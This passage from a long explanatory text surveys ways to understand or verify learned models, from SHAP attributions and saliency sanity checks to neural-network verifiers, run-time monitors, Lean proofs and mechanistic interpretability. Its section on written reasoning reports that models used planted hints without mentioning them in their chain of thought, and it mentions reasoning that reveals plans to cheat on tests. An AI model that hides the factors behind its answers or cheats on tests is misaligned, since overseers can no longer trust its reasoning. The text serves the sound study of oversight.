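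### SHAP shares out the prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. It uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 70% risk of default for anyone who both missed a payment and changed jobs in the past year, and 30% for everyone else. Half of all applicants missed a payment, half changed jobs, and the two are independent. A quarter therefore did both, and the average prediction is 40%.

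Anna missed a payment and changed jobs, so her prediction is 70%. SHAP shares out the extra 30 points by revealing her facts one at a time:

- If the missed payment comes first, the average prediction rises from 40% to 50%, because half the people who missed a payment also changed jobs. The job change then raises it to 70%. The missed payment gets 10 points and the job change 20.
- If the job change comes first, it gets 10 points and the missed payment gets 20.

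The average over both orders is 15 points each, and 40 + 15 + 15 = 70. For any number of inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs without i, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. With 30 inputs there are over a billion sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the shares.

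Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing a prediction among the inputs has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

### What the shares leave out

In the lender's model, neither fact raises the risk unless the other is also present. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it has disappeared from the explanation. A second model with no interaction gives Anna exactly the same numbers:

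| Past year | Lender's model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 10% |
| Missed payment only | 30% | 40% |
| Job change only | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

The second model's average is also 40%, and each fact again gets 15 points. If the lender accepts anyone whose risk is below 35%, Anna could qualify under the first model by keeping up her payments for a year. Under the second model she would also have to stay in her job. Removing one 15-point fact would not bring her risk down to 55% under either model, though she might reasonably guess that it would.

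The shares also depend on the people Anna is compared with. If only one applicant in ten had missed a payment, the missed payment would get 27 points and the job change 11, even though the lender's model still treats the two facts the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness theorem applies only after somebody has chosen v, and that this choice matters.

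More than one choice of v is reasonable. Lundberg and Lee define v by averaging the model's output over people who share the known facts, but they often simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent. Suppose the people who missed a payment are exactly the people who changed jobs, and a model looks only at missed payments. The job change then gets half the credit under the definition and none under the simplification.

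### A perfect explanation would be the model

Rudin argues more generally that an explanation matching the black box on every input would compute the same function, so people could use it instead of the black box. If the explanation is simpler because it leaves something out, it must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

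That conclusion is too strong. The sine polynomial is also wrong almost everywhere, but people can rely on it because they know its maximum error over a given range. Explanations rarely come with such a bound. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they understood, each of which used at most ten words from any one text, and it found over 90% of the words that mattered. This is encouraging for small models, but nobody can run the same test on a large network, because nobody knows which inputs matter to it.

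Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may not describe how the model calculates them. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to COMPAS's re-arrest scores. The linear model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not have done so. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems not to be linear, so a linear model could use race to make up for a curve it couldn't fit. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

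An explanation like Anna's doesn't make the model analysable either. Her two 15s don't even determine what the lender's model would predict if she had kept her job.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

An attribution may not be a reliable guide to small changes, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower Anna's risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if an input's share in an additive model depends only on that input's curve. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of a network's output along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one.

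The sine function shows how this trouble arises. When a function has only one input, completeness requires that input's share to equal the output minus the average output. Sine averages 0 over a full cycle and is about 0.71 at both π/4 and 3π/4, so x gets a share of about 0.71 at both points, even though sine is rising at π/4 and falling at 3π/4.

In the theorem, a user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Specificity is the probability that she accepts the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she accepts the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. For any rule she might use,

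specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

She could reach a total of 1 by tossing a coin. The proof shows that any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution. One can leave a function unchanged near the input and change it further away until its average produces the desired attribution.

The theorem applies only if the input can vary over a range and the comparison data includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The possible models must also include functions that bend in the required way, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows the model is linear, in which case most attribution methods work.

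Because this is a worst-case result, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. For 20 examples per data set, they compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when one input moved up or down by as much as a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the network's behaviour near the example, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

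Their alternative is to change the input and rerun the model, many times if necessary. In one example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in ten pixels, perhaps a watermark on an X-ray, changes the output by more than 1%. If the model's Lipschitz constant (its maximum steepness) is at most 1, about 20,000 queries will detect this effect more than 90% of the time. This is black-box testing, so it again requires a known limit on steepness and becomes impractical when many inputs change together.

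### Saliency maps and random networks

For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the network's output. Rudin shows that, for a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map for "husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The map may therefore show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

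In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the trained network at all. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise even though they have no real connection with the images.

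The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The plain gradient measures how much the output changes with each pixel, and GradCAM works from the last of the network's image-filtering layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were randomised. With Integrated Gradients, people could still make out the shape of a bird after several layers had been randomised, although the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that has no access to the network, produced strikingly similar pictures. People may find a saliency map convincing because it outlines the object, but an outline can come from the photograph alone.

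These failures depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed this modified test. A method that fails one check may therefore still be useful for other tasks. Passing a check is limited evidence too, because a map can respond to the network and still be wrong, and researchers generally don't have a correct map to compare it with. People can also manipulate explanations.

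### Written reasoning

Language models can produce explanations in words, and many write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same problem arises here, even though this text looks much more like a description of the process than a list of numbers does.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes an earlier system in which one model chose actions in a game and another learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. The explanations could be entirely plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions. The article notes that people may also decide by one process and explain by another. In university admissions, for example, talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

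A chain of thought is more closely connected to the answer, because the same network writes both and uses the chain of thought as part of its input when computing the answer. But information in the question can also affect the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic researchers ran such tests in 2025 on the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1, and found that when the models used a hint, they usually didn't mention it.

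A reader therefore can't rule out a factor just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it. The text can still be worth reading, because if it contains a plan to cheat on a test, for example, a supervisor has good reason to investigate even if it leaves other things out.

### Do people catch more mistakes?

Explanations may not match the model, and even a perfectly accurate one helps only if people can use it, which depends on what they want it for. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should specify which property they mean. The properties it describes include algorithmic transparency, simulatability (a person can step through the model) and decomposability (each part of the model has a meaning). It treats post hoc interpretability as a separate property, which consists of useful information about a model, such as a similar past case,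 that needn't reveal how the model works.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the expectation that someone who can simulate a model will also notice its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Some participants saw a model with two inputs and others a model with eight. In each group, some saw the coefficients and others only the predictions. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

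The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, they saw ten typical ones and then two odd ones. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at predicting what it would do. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, even though following them more closely would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's error less than people who couldn't.

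A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference in error detection disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again did worse when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

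These results count against readable models as well as explanations, but only for judging cases one at a time, as the lay participants did with apartments. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the coefficients and seeing that the model overvalued bathrooms. The doctors who found the asthma error had also examined the model itself. A readable model may therefore help experts find faults before anyone uses it, but do little for a busy person deciding a single case.

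### Debugging and contesting decisions

Defenders of post hoc explanations can accept that these explanations prove nothing, because a programmer looking for a fault only needs a good hint about where to look and can check it separately.

Ribeiro and colleagues have some evidence that explanations help people judge and improve a classifier. They trained a second version of their religion classifier after removing many of the misleading words. The original scored 94.0% on held-back posts and the cleaned version scored 88.6%, but on web pages from elsewhere the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. Anyone choosing by the test score would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. When people with no expertise in machine learning looked at explanations from both, most picked the better classifier. Other lay users improved the original by marking words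 to delete, in under 11 minutes over three rounds.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered twice about the same pictures, so a second look may account for some of the change. The experiment also leaves open whether explanations would have made them distrust a good classifier. But it is easy to test whether the classifier relies on snow by giving it pictures of a husky in snow and a wolf on grass.

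The limits of explanations are more serious when someone wants to contest a decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a loan applicant who wants the reasons for a refusal so that she can challenge a false premise or make a stronger application next time. An applicant who never missed a payment can spot the mistake if an attribution lists a missed payment. Under the version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent, a nonzero share for that input, if calculated exactly, also proves that the model uses it for at least some applicants.

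The explanation doesn't prove that correcting the mistake would change Anna's result. Whatever legal right she may have to an explanation, she would learn more if the lender corrected the record and ran the model again. Her predicted risk would fall from 70% to 30%, and she would get the loan.

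## Can a learned function be proved safe without being understood?

When a lender reruns its model on a corrected record, it learns what the model predicts for one applicant. Someone who has the weights can sometimes learn about a whole range of inputs at once by using a verifier, a program that searches for a proof of a statement covering all of them. The verifier treats the weights as numbers in a long calculation, so nobody needs to know what any of them means.

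### A proof about two units

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

Suppose an engineer needs to know that the output never exceeds 0.6. The cheapest way to get a bound is interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity in the calculation with the range of values it can take:

1. 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
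2. 2x − 1.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 and 1 − 0, which is the range from −0.5 to 1.

This bound holds for every input, and it would be enough if an output of 1.2 were acceptable. But it doesn't show whether the output can exceed 0.6, because the last step pairs the highest output of one unit with the lowest output of the other, although no single x produces both.

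The engineer can find the exact range by splitting the inputs into cases. The first unit turns on at x = 0.5 and the second at x = 0.75, and between those points the network follows a single straight-line formula:

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | off | off | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | on | off | 2x − 1, which rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | on | on | (2x − 1) − (2x − 1.5) = 0.5 |

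The output therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, which proves that it never exceeds 0.6. The claim that it never exceeds 0.4 is false, because the table shows an output of 0.5 at x = 0.8. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network.

Better bounds can reduce the amount of splitting. If t is between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) never rises above the line (t + 1)/2. For any t, it never falls below the line αt, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The first unit therefore outputs at most x. With α = 0.5, the second unit outputs at least 0.5 × (2x − 1.5), or x − 0.75. Subtracting this lower bound from x leaves 0.75, so the network's output is at most 0.75 everywhere.

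That is still above 0.6, but now one split, at x = 0.75, is enough. When x is above 0.75, the output is exactly 0.5. When x is below 0.75, the second unit is off, and the same kind of line bounds the first unit's output by 2x/3, which can't exceed 0.5.

The strongest verifiers work like this on a much larger scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes α,β-CROWN, the winner of this annual contest for such programs. It computes straight-line bounds for each layer, adjusts slopes like α to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds don't settle it.

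### Too many cases

The two units above needed only three cases, but n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which trying every combination would have meant about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but nobody knows a method that can always quickly find one or show that there is none. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

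Verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c be inputs that equal 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A unit that computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if all three statements are false and 0 if at least one is true. With a unit like this for every clue, the network can produce a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also be a fast method for solving every puzzle of this kind.

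This is another worst-case result, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 true-or-false statements each. Four verifiers solved all of them.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input that would break the property. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two numbers that may temporarily be inconsistent, then adjusts them to repair the inconsistencies. It saves work by splitting a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to, which *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls lazy splitting. If every case leads to a contradiction, no input breaks the property.

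Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many ReLUs during a search. Their algorithm, Reluplex, could handle networks ten times as large as those earlier tools had verified. Some of those earlier networks had only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The networks that Katz and colleagues verified came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for many encounters between two aircraft and stored the results in a table. The table was a documented model, but it needed a lot of memory for an aircraft's computer, so the designers trained 45 small networks to approximate it in far less space.

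Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the speeds and courses of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisory "clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can stay on its course, and the other four tell it to turn.

An engineer could look up any entry in the table, but the networks' advice might differ from it, and reading their weights wouldn't reveal where. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties that any sensible version of the system should have. For example, the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. Katz and colleagues also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes don't alter the advice.

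These proofs cover every combination of the five inputs in the stated ranges, coverage that Parnas and Boiten thought testing could never provide. Nobody had to work out why the networks gave the advice they did. But the conditions were unusually good, because the networks had few inputs, each input had a physical meaning, and aviation engineers could write down what safe advice looks like.

Researchers have used the ACAS Xu networks as a standard test ever since. They check ten properties, four on all 45 networks and six on a single network each, which makes 186 problems. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on each problem and didn't finish some. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

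The best-known verified networks break about a quarter of the properties in the test. The 2026 competition also included 50 problems about monotonicity, roughly whether an output always moves in the same direction as an input. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. The organisers haven't yet published a description of these problems, so it is hard to judge how much the failures would matter in flight. A failed property doesn't necessarily mean a collision, but the counterexample gives engineers the exact inputs to examine.

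One entrant, SobolBox, doesn't use the network's weights. It chooses sample inputs, runs the network and searches near the highest and lowest outputs. On the 186 ACAS Xu problems, it found 42 of the 47 violations. On a set of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs instead of five, it found only 203 of 662, although with a much shorter time limit. Black-box search can work well for finding faults when a network has few inputs. SobolBox also reports that a property holds when its samples suggest so, but its author says these reports aren't proofs.

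### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. A proof can therefore be correct for the network on paper and wrong for the network that actually runs. A small example is

g(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

For x between 0 and 1, g(x) equals x exactly, so it is easy to prove that g(0.9) is 0.9. But a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers can't represent 16,777,216.9. It rounds this to 16,777,216, and the network outputs 0.

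Trained networks rarely contain such extreme weights, and the errors are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is very close to the limit the property sets. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the stated conditions by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, so one verifier could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

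In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the stated conditions exactly, and they ran the network themselves to check its output. If the output broke the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the entrant kept its points but couldn't overturn another entrant's proof. The organisers admit this is a compromise, because their own run also involves rounding.

A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds at every step. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. An engineer who relies on a proof should know whether it covers the arithmetic of the computer that will run the network, including the order in which that computer adds numbers.

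### How large a network can people verify?

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020. They give each verifier the same problems and time limits. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, with no penalty for running out of time.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, on 25 sets of problems. It won again in 2026, when there were 30 sets. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

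| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the VGG16 problems, the verifier checks whether small changes to a photograph, sometimes to just one pixel, can alter the network's answer. When the allowed changes are tiny, most units stay on or stay off across all of them, so the verifier has to consider separate on and off cases for only a few units. The same network would be much harder to verify over a wide range of inputs.

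Vision transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size because they multiply varying quantities together, while a ReLU network only takes weighted sums and sets negative results to zero. The transformers in that set are easier to verify than standard ones because they have only two or three layers and a simpler version of one standard component. But the set also leaves out problems that a basic method could solve, so the 123 proofs understate how often verification succeeds on these networks.

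Language models are also transformers, but much larger. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that they can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16. Size alone doesn't determine whether a property can be proved, so a narrow property of a large language model may one day be provable. But no result in the competition comes close to proving how such a model behaves in ordinary use.

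Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but it usually becomes less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, supplied classifiers trained in this way on small photographs from ten categories. In one test, each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. One network classified 83.5% of the original photographs correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier also proved that no allowed change would make it wrong. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

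### Nobody can define a pedestrian

A proof that small changes don't alter an answer is useful against an attacker who makes such changes, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a verifier may be able to prove that the network will keep making that mistake under every allowed change to the picture. The proof also doesn't cover a pedestrian who bends down or carries an umbrella, because these greatly change thousands of pixels.

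Engineers would like to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one in the picture. To state this mathematically, they would need a formula that separates all the pixel arrays that show pedestrians from all those that don't. Such a formula could replace the network, but nobody has one for pedestrians, or for tumours on a CT scan.

The requirement "give an honest answer" is harder still. Suppose a traveller asks a language model whether a certain bridge is open. The right answer may change overnight while the question stays the same, so no rule based only on the words could determine which answers are true. An answer can also mislead by omission even when every detail in it is true. Dolcetti and colleagues note that even identifying the properties to verify is more difficult for models that generate text or images than for classifiers.

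Researchers have tried to get around this problem by proving properties that any good answer must have, without defining the good answer itself. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Its engineers have no formula for the true lifetime, but they can require that small changes in the sensor readings don't change the estimate much, that the estimate moves in the right direction as the readings change, and that it stays in an expected range under stated conditions. Verifiers proved 45 of the 62 requirements and disproved the other 17. Engineers can fix a network that fails such a check, but one that passes may still give bad estimates.

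Another approach uses a second network to describe the possible inputs. In one set of problems, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The researchers attached a second network that draws each image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for other variation in the scene, so they didn't have to define a realistic image. Verifiers could then check every combination of those four numbers, and proved that the steering stayed within set limits in 59 of 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the second network can produce, but a real camera may capture something that network never draws, such as a puddle.

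The sentence classifiers in the competition have a similar weakness. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Its makers reworded each question in many ways and used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers. Then they drew the smallest box around those numbers and used verifiers to check whether the classifier would recognise everything inside it. Across this classifier and one for medical questions, the best verifiers proved 418 of 1,080 such claims and disproved 662. Some points in a box may not match any sentence, though, so a counterexample can be harmless. A user's wording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

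### Specifying the whole system

Sanjit Seshia, of the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues think that engineers may not need to specify the learned part at all. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) recommends specifying the whole system instead. For a self-driving car, the specification could require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This is easy to state precisely without mentioning pedestrians or any network. Specifying the whole system is close to Parnas's advice to change a problem that is too hard.

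A verifier then needs three things:

- S, a model of the system.
- E, a model of its environment.
- Φ, the property to prove.

Formal verification tries to show that a system S satisfies a property Φ in an environment E. Specifying the behaviour of the whole car, rather than of the learned function alone, makes Φ easier to write but E much harder to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic. If E allows other cars to do anything, the verifier will report many crashes that would never happen. If E is too narrow, the proof won't apply on a real road.

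Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions that are enough to guarantee Φ and that the car can check while it drives. One assumption might be that no nearby vehicle exceeds a certain speed. If a sensor shows that one does, the car can at least detect that its guarantee no longer holds and switch to more cautious behaviour. They had found such assumptions only in simple cases and thought that practical use would need more research.

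The idea works best when people can measure what they care about without using the learned function. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an object without identifying it. But a car that must give way to people and may drive over a plastic bag has to tell them apart, which again raises the problem of defining a pedestrian. For a language model that answers questions, it is hard to think of a comparable measurement.

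### Guesses that can't make the result wrong

A proof about the whole system can leave one part unexplained if no mistake in that part can break the guarantee. Parnas, for all his distrust of heuristics, accepts them on this condition. In his Communications of the ACM column, he allows a program to use a heuristic in two situations:

- The specification permits several solutions, and the heuristic chooses one of them or decides in what order to present them.
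- The heuristic speeds up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none.

Verifiers depend on heuristics to choose the slopes of their bounds and to decide which unit to split first. In the two-unit network, any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, and a bad choice only makes the bound looser. α,β-CROWN can therefore choose its slopes by gradient ascent, the maximizing version of gradient descent, without making its proofs invalid. A bad guess about which unit to split makes the search take longer, but the verifier still has to cover every case before it can report a proof.

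Parnas wrote about hand-written rules of thumb, but his two conditions don't depend on who or what makes the guess. A huge neural network could choose the slopes or the order of the splits without anyone needing to understand the network.

The same reasoning applies to any answer that is hard to find and easy to check. If a black box reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. Computer scientists call such supporting evidence a certificate. It is more difficult to provide one for a claim that something doesn't exist, such as a counterexample to a safety property. The verifier has to supply the list of cases it considered, with a bound for each. For the two-unit network, two lines are enough:

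- If x is at most 0.75, the output is at most 2x/3, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.75, the output is 0.5.

A short, separate program can check each line and confirm that the cases cover every input. For a large network, the list of cases may be enormous, but checking it can still be much simpler than finding it.

The competition's results show why such certificates would help. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and Agate, an unfinished entrant, did so 955 times, partly because of a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

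Vibecheck came second. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes the program. It had no recorded errors in the main track, but unless another program checks its proofs, anyone who relies on them is relying on code generated by a learned function.

Without certificates, the organisers can't always tell whether a claimed proof is real. For the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT received full marks because nobody had found a counterexample. It may have proved all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its report alone isn't enough to show that it did. Ladner and colleagues describe certificates for proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

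Learned functions can also help prove properties of physical systems. To show that a drone will settle into a steady hover, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and keeps falling until the drone is steady. Finding one by hand is difficult, so researchers train a network to represent it and then use a verifier to check whether it falls everywhere in a given region. In one set of 80 such problems, the best verifiers proved 68 and disproved 12. The proofs don't depend on how the function was found. However, the drone's motion was also represented by a small network, trained to imitate the physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

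### A simple controller standing by

Engineers can also use run-time assurance, which means checking a learned part while it runs and taking control away from it when necessary. A complicated controller, such as a neural network, normally controls the system. A simple monitor checks for danger, and a simple backup controller takes over in time to prevent harm. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup, but not the network.

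Suppose a network drives a car along a straight road, and the backup can only brake as hard as possible. The monitor must switch to the backup while there is still room to stop. The distance it needs to allow is

D = vt + ½bt² + (v + bt)²/(2a)

where

- v is the car's speed.
- t is the longest time the network can stay in control after a check before the brakes take hold.
- b is the fastest the car can accelerate.
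- a is the slowest it can decelerate under full braking.

The first two terms add up to the distance the car travels before the brakes take hold if the network accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop. At 15 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, b = 3 metres per second squared and a = 6 metres per second squared, D is about 31 metres. If the monitor brakes whenever the nearest object ahead is closer than D, the car will stop before hitting a stationary object, whatever the network does.

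This satisfies Parnas's condition for choosing among acceptable solutions. As long as the road is clear for more than 31 metres, any speed the network chooses is acceptable, because the car can still stop. The network's choice affects how comfortable the ride is, but it can't cause this kind of crash.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the numbers. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs about 53 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 31 metres will brake too late. The guarantee also assumes that the scanner detects the object and that the object stays still. Engineers can allow for rain and moving traffic with larger margins, but the monitor will then interrupt the network more often, and if the margins are too large, the car will hardly move in a busy street.

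Run-time assurance also needs a safe backup and a monitor that can detect danger without the network's help. A car's backup can usually just stop the car, but an aircraft's backup has to keep it flying safely. A language model could always refuse to answer as its backup, but nobody has a simple, verified monitor that can detect when an answer is about to be dishonest.

### Machine-written mathematics

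Mathematics is unusually well suited to output checking because a theorem is already a precise claim. Lean, a proof assistant, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. A small part of Lean does the final checking, and a proof it accepts is equally reliable whether it came from a professor or a language model that is often wrong.

The model can guess freely because Lean rejects any invalid proof. This is nearly the situation in Parnas's second condition, except that a language model's search usually isn't complete, so its failure to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

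In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models, some with Lean proofs and some without. Mathematicians who want to rely on a result with a Lean proof don't have to follow the proof, but they do have to understand the definitions and the final claim, which are often far shorter. This is because a valid proof can establish a worthless theorem. For example, "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true, because there are no such numbers. In advanced mathematics, a slip in one definition could make a formal theorem just as empty, and the problem could be much harder to notice.

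If a manuscript has no Lean proof, readers have to check the argument themselves, as they would with a human author's. The usual signs of trouble may be less reliable, because a language model can write a false step as fluently as a true one. Lean proofs for other manuscripts are little help, because they show that the model can produce correct mathematics, but an argument that Lean hasn't checked could still contain an unnoticed mistake.

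## Can the missing description be recovered by taking the network apart?

Proofs and output checks both require someone to state which answers are acceptable, and nobody can do that for most uses of a language model. Another option is to find out what the trained network computes and write the description afterwards. This can work only if learned functions have structure to describe, and critics of these functions assume they have none. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability test that assumption by trying to work out which algorithm a network carries out from its weights and internal activity.

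### Addition on a circle

Their clearest success is a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 70 + 60 = 130 wraps round to 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with over 200,000 weights on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those sums and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of the others right.

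Nobody had told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it used trigonometry. For 70 + 60, the calculation goes like this:

1. The network gives each number n a position on a circle, 14n/113 of a turn from the start. Leaving out whole turns, 70 is at 242° and 60 is at 156°.
2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum. The angles add up to 398°, which is the same as 38°. The network works with sines and cosines instead of angles, so it uses the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y and a similar one for sine.
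3. It scores every possible answer from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The number 17 is also at 38°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.
4. It does the same on four more circles, with 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14, and adds up the scores.

One circle would not be enough to separate the right answer, 17, from 25. On the first circle, 25 is at 35°, about 3° from 17, and scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

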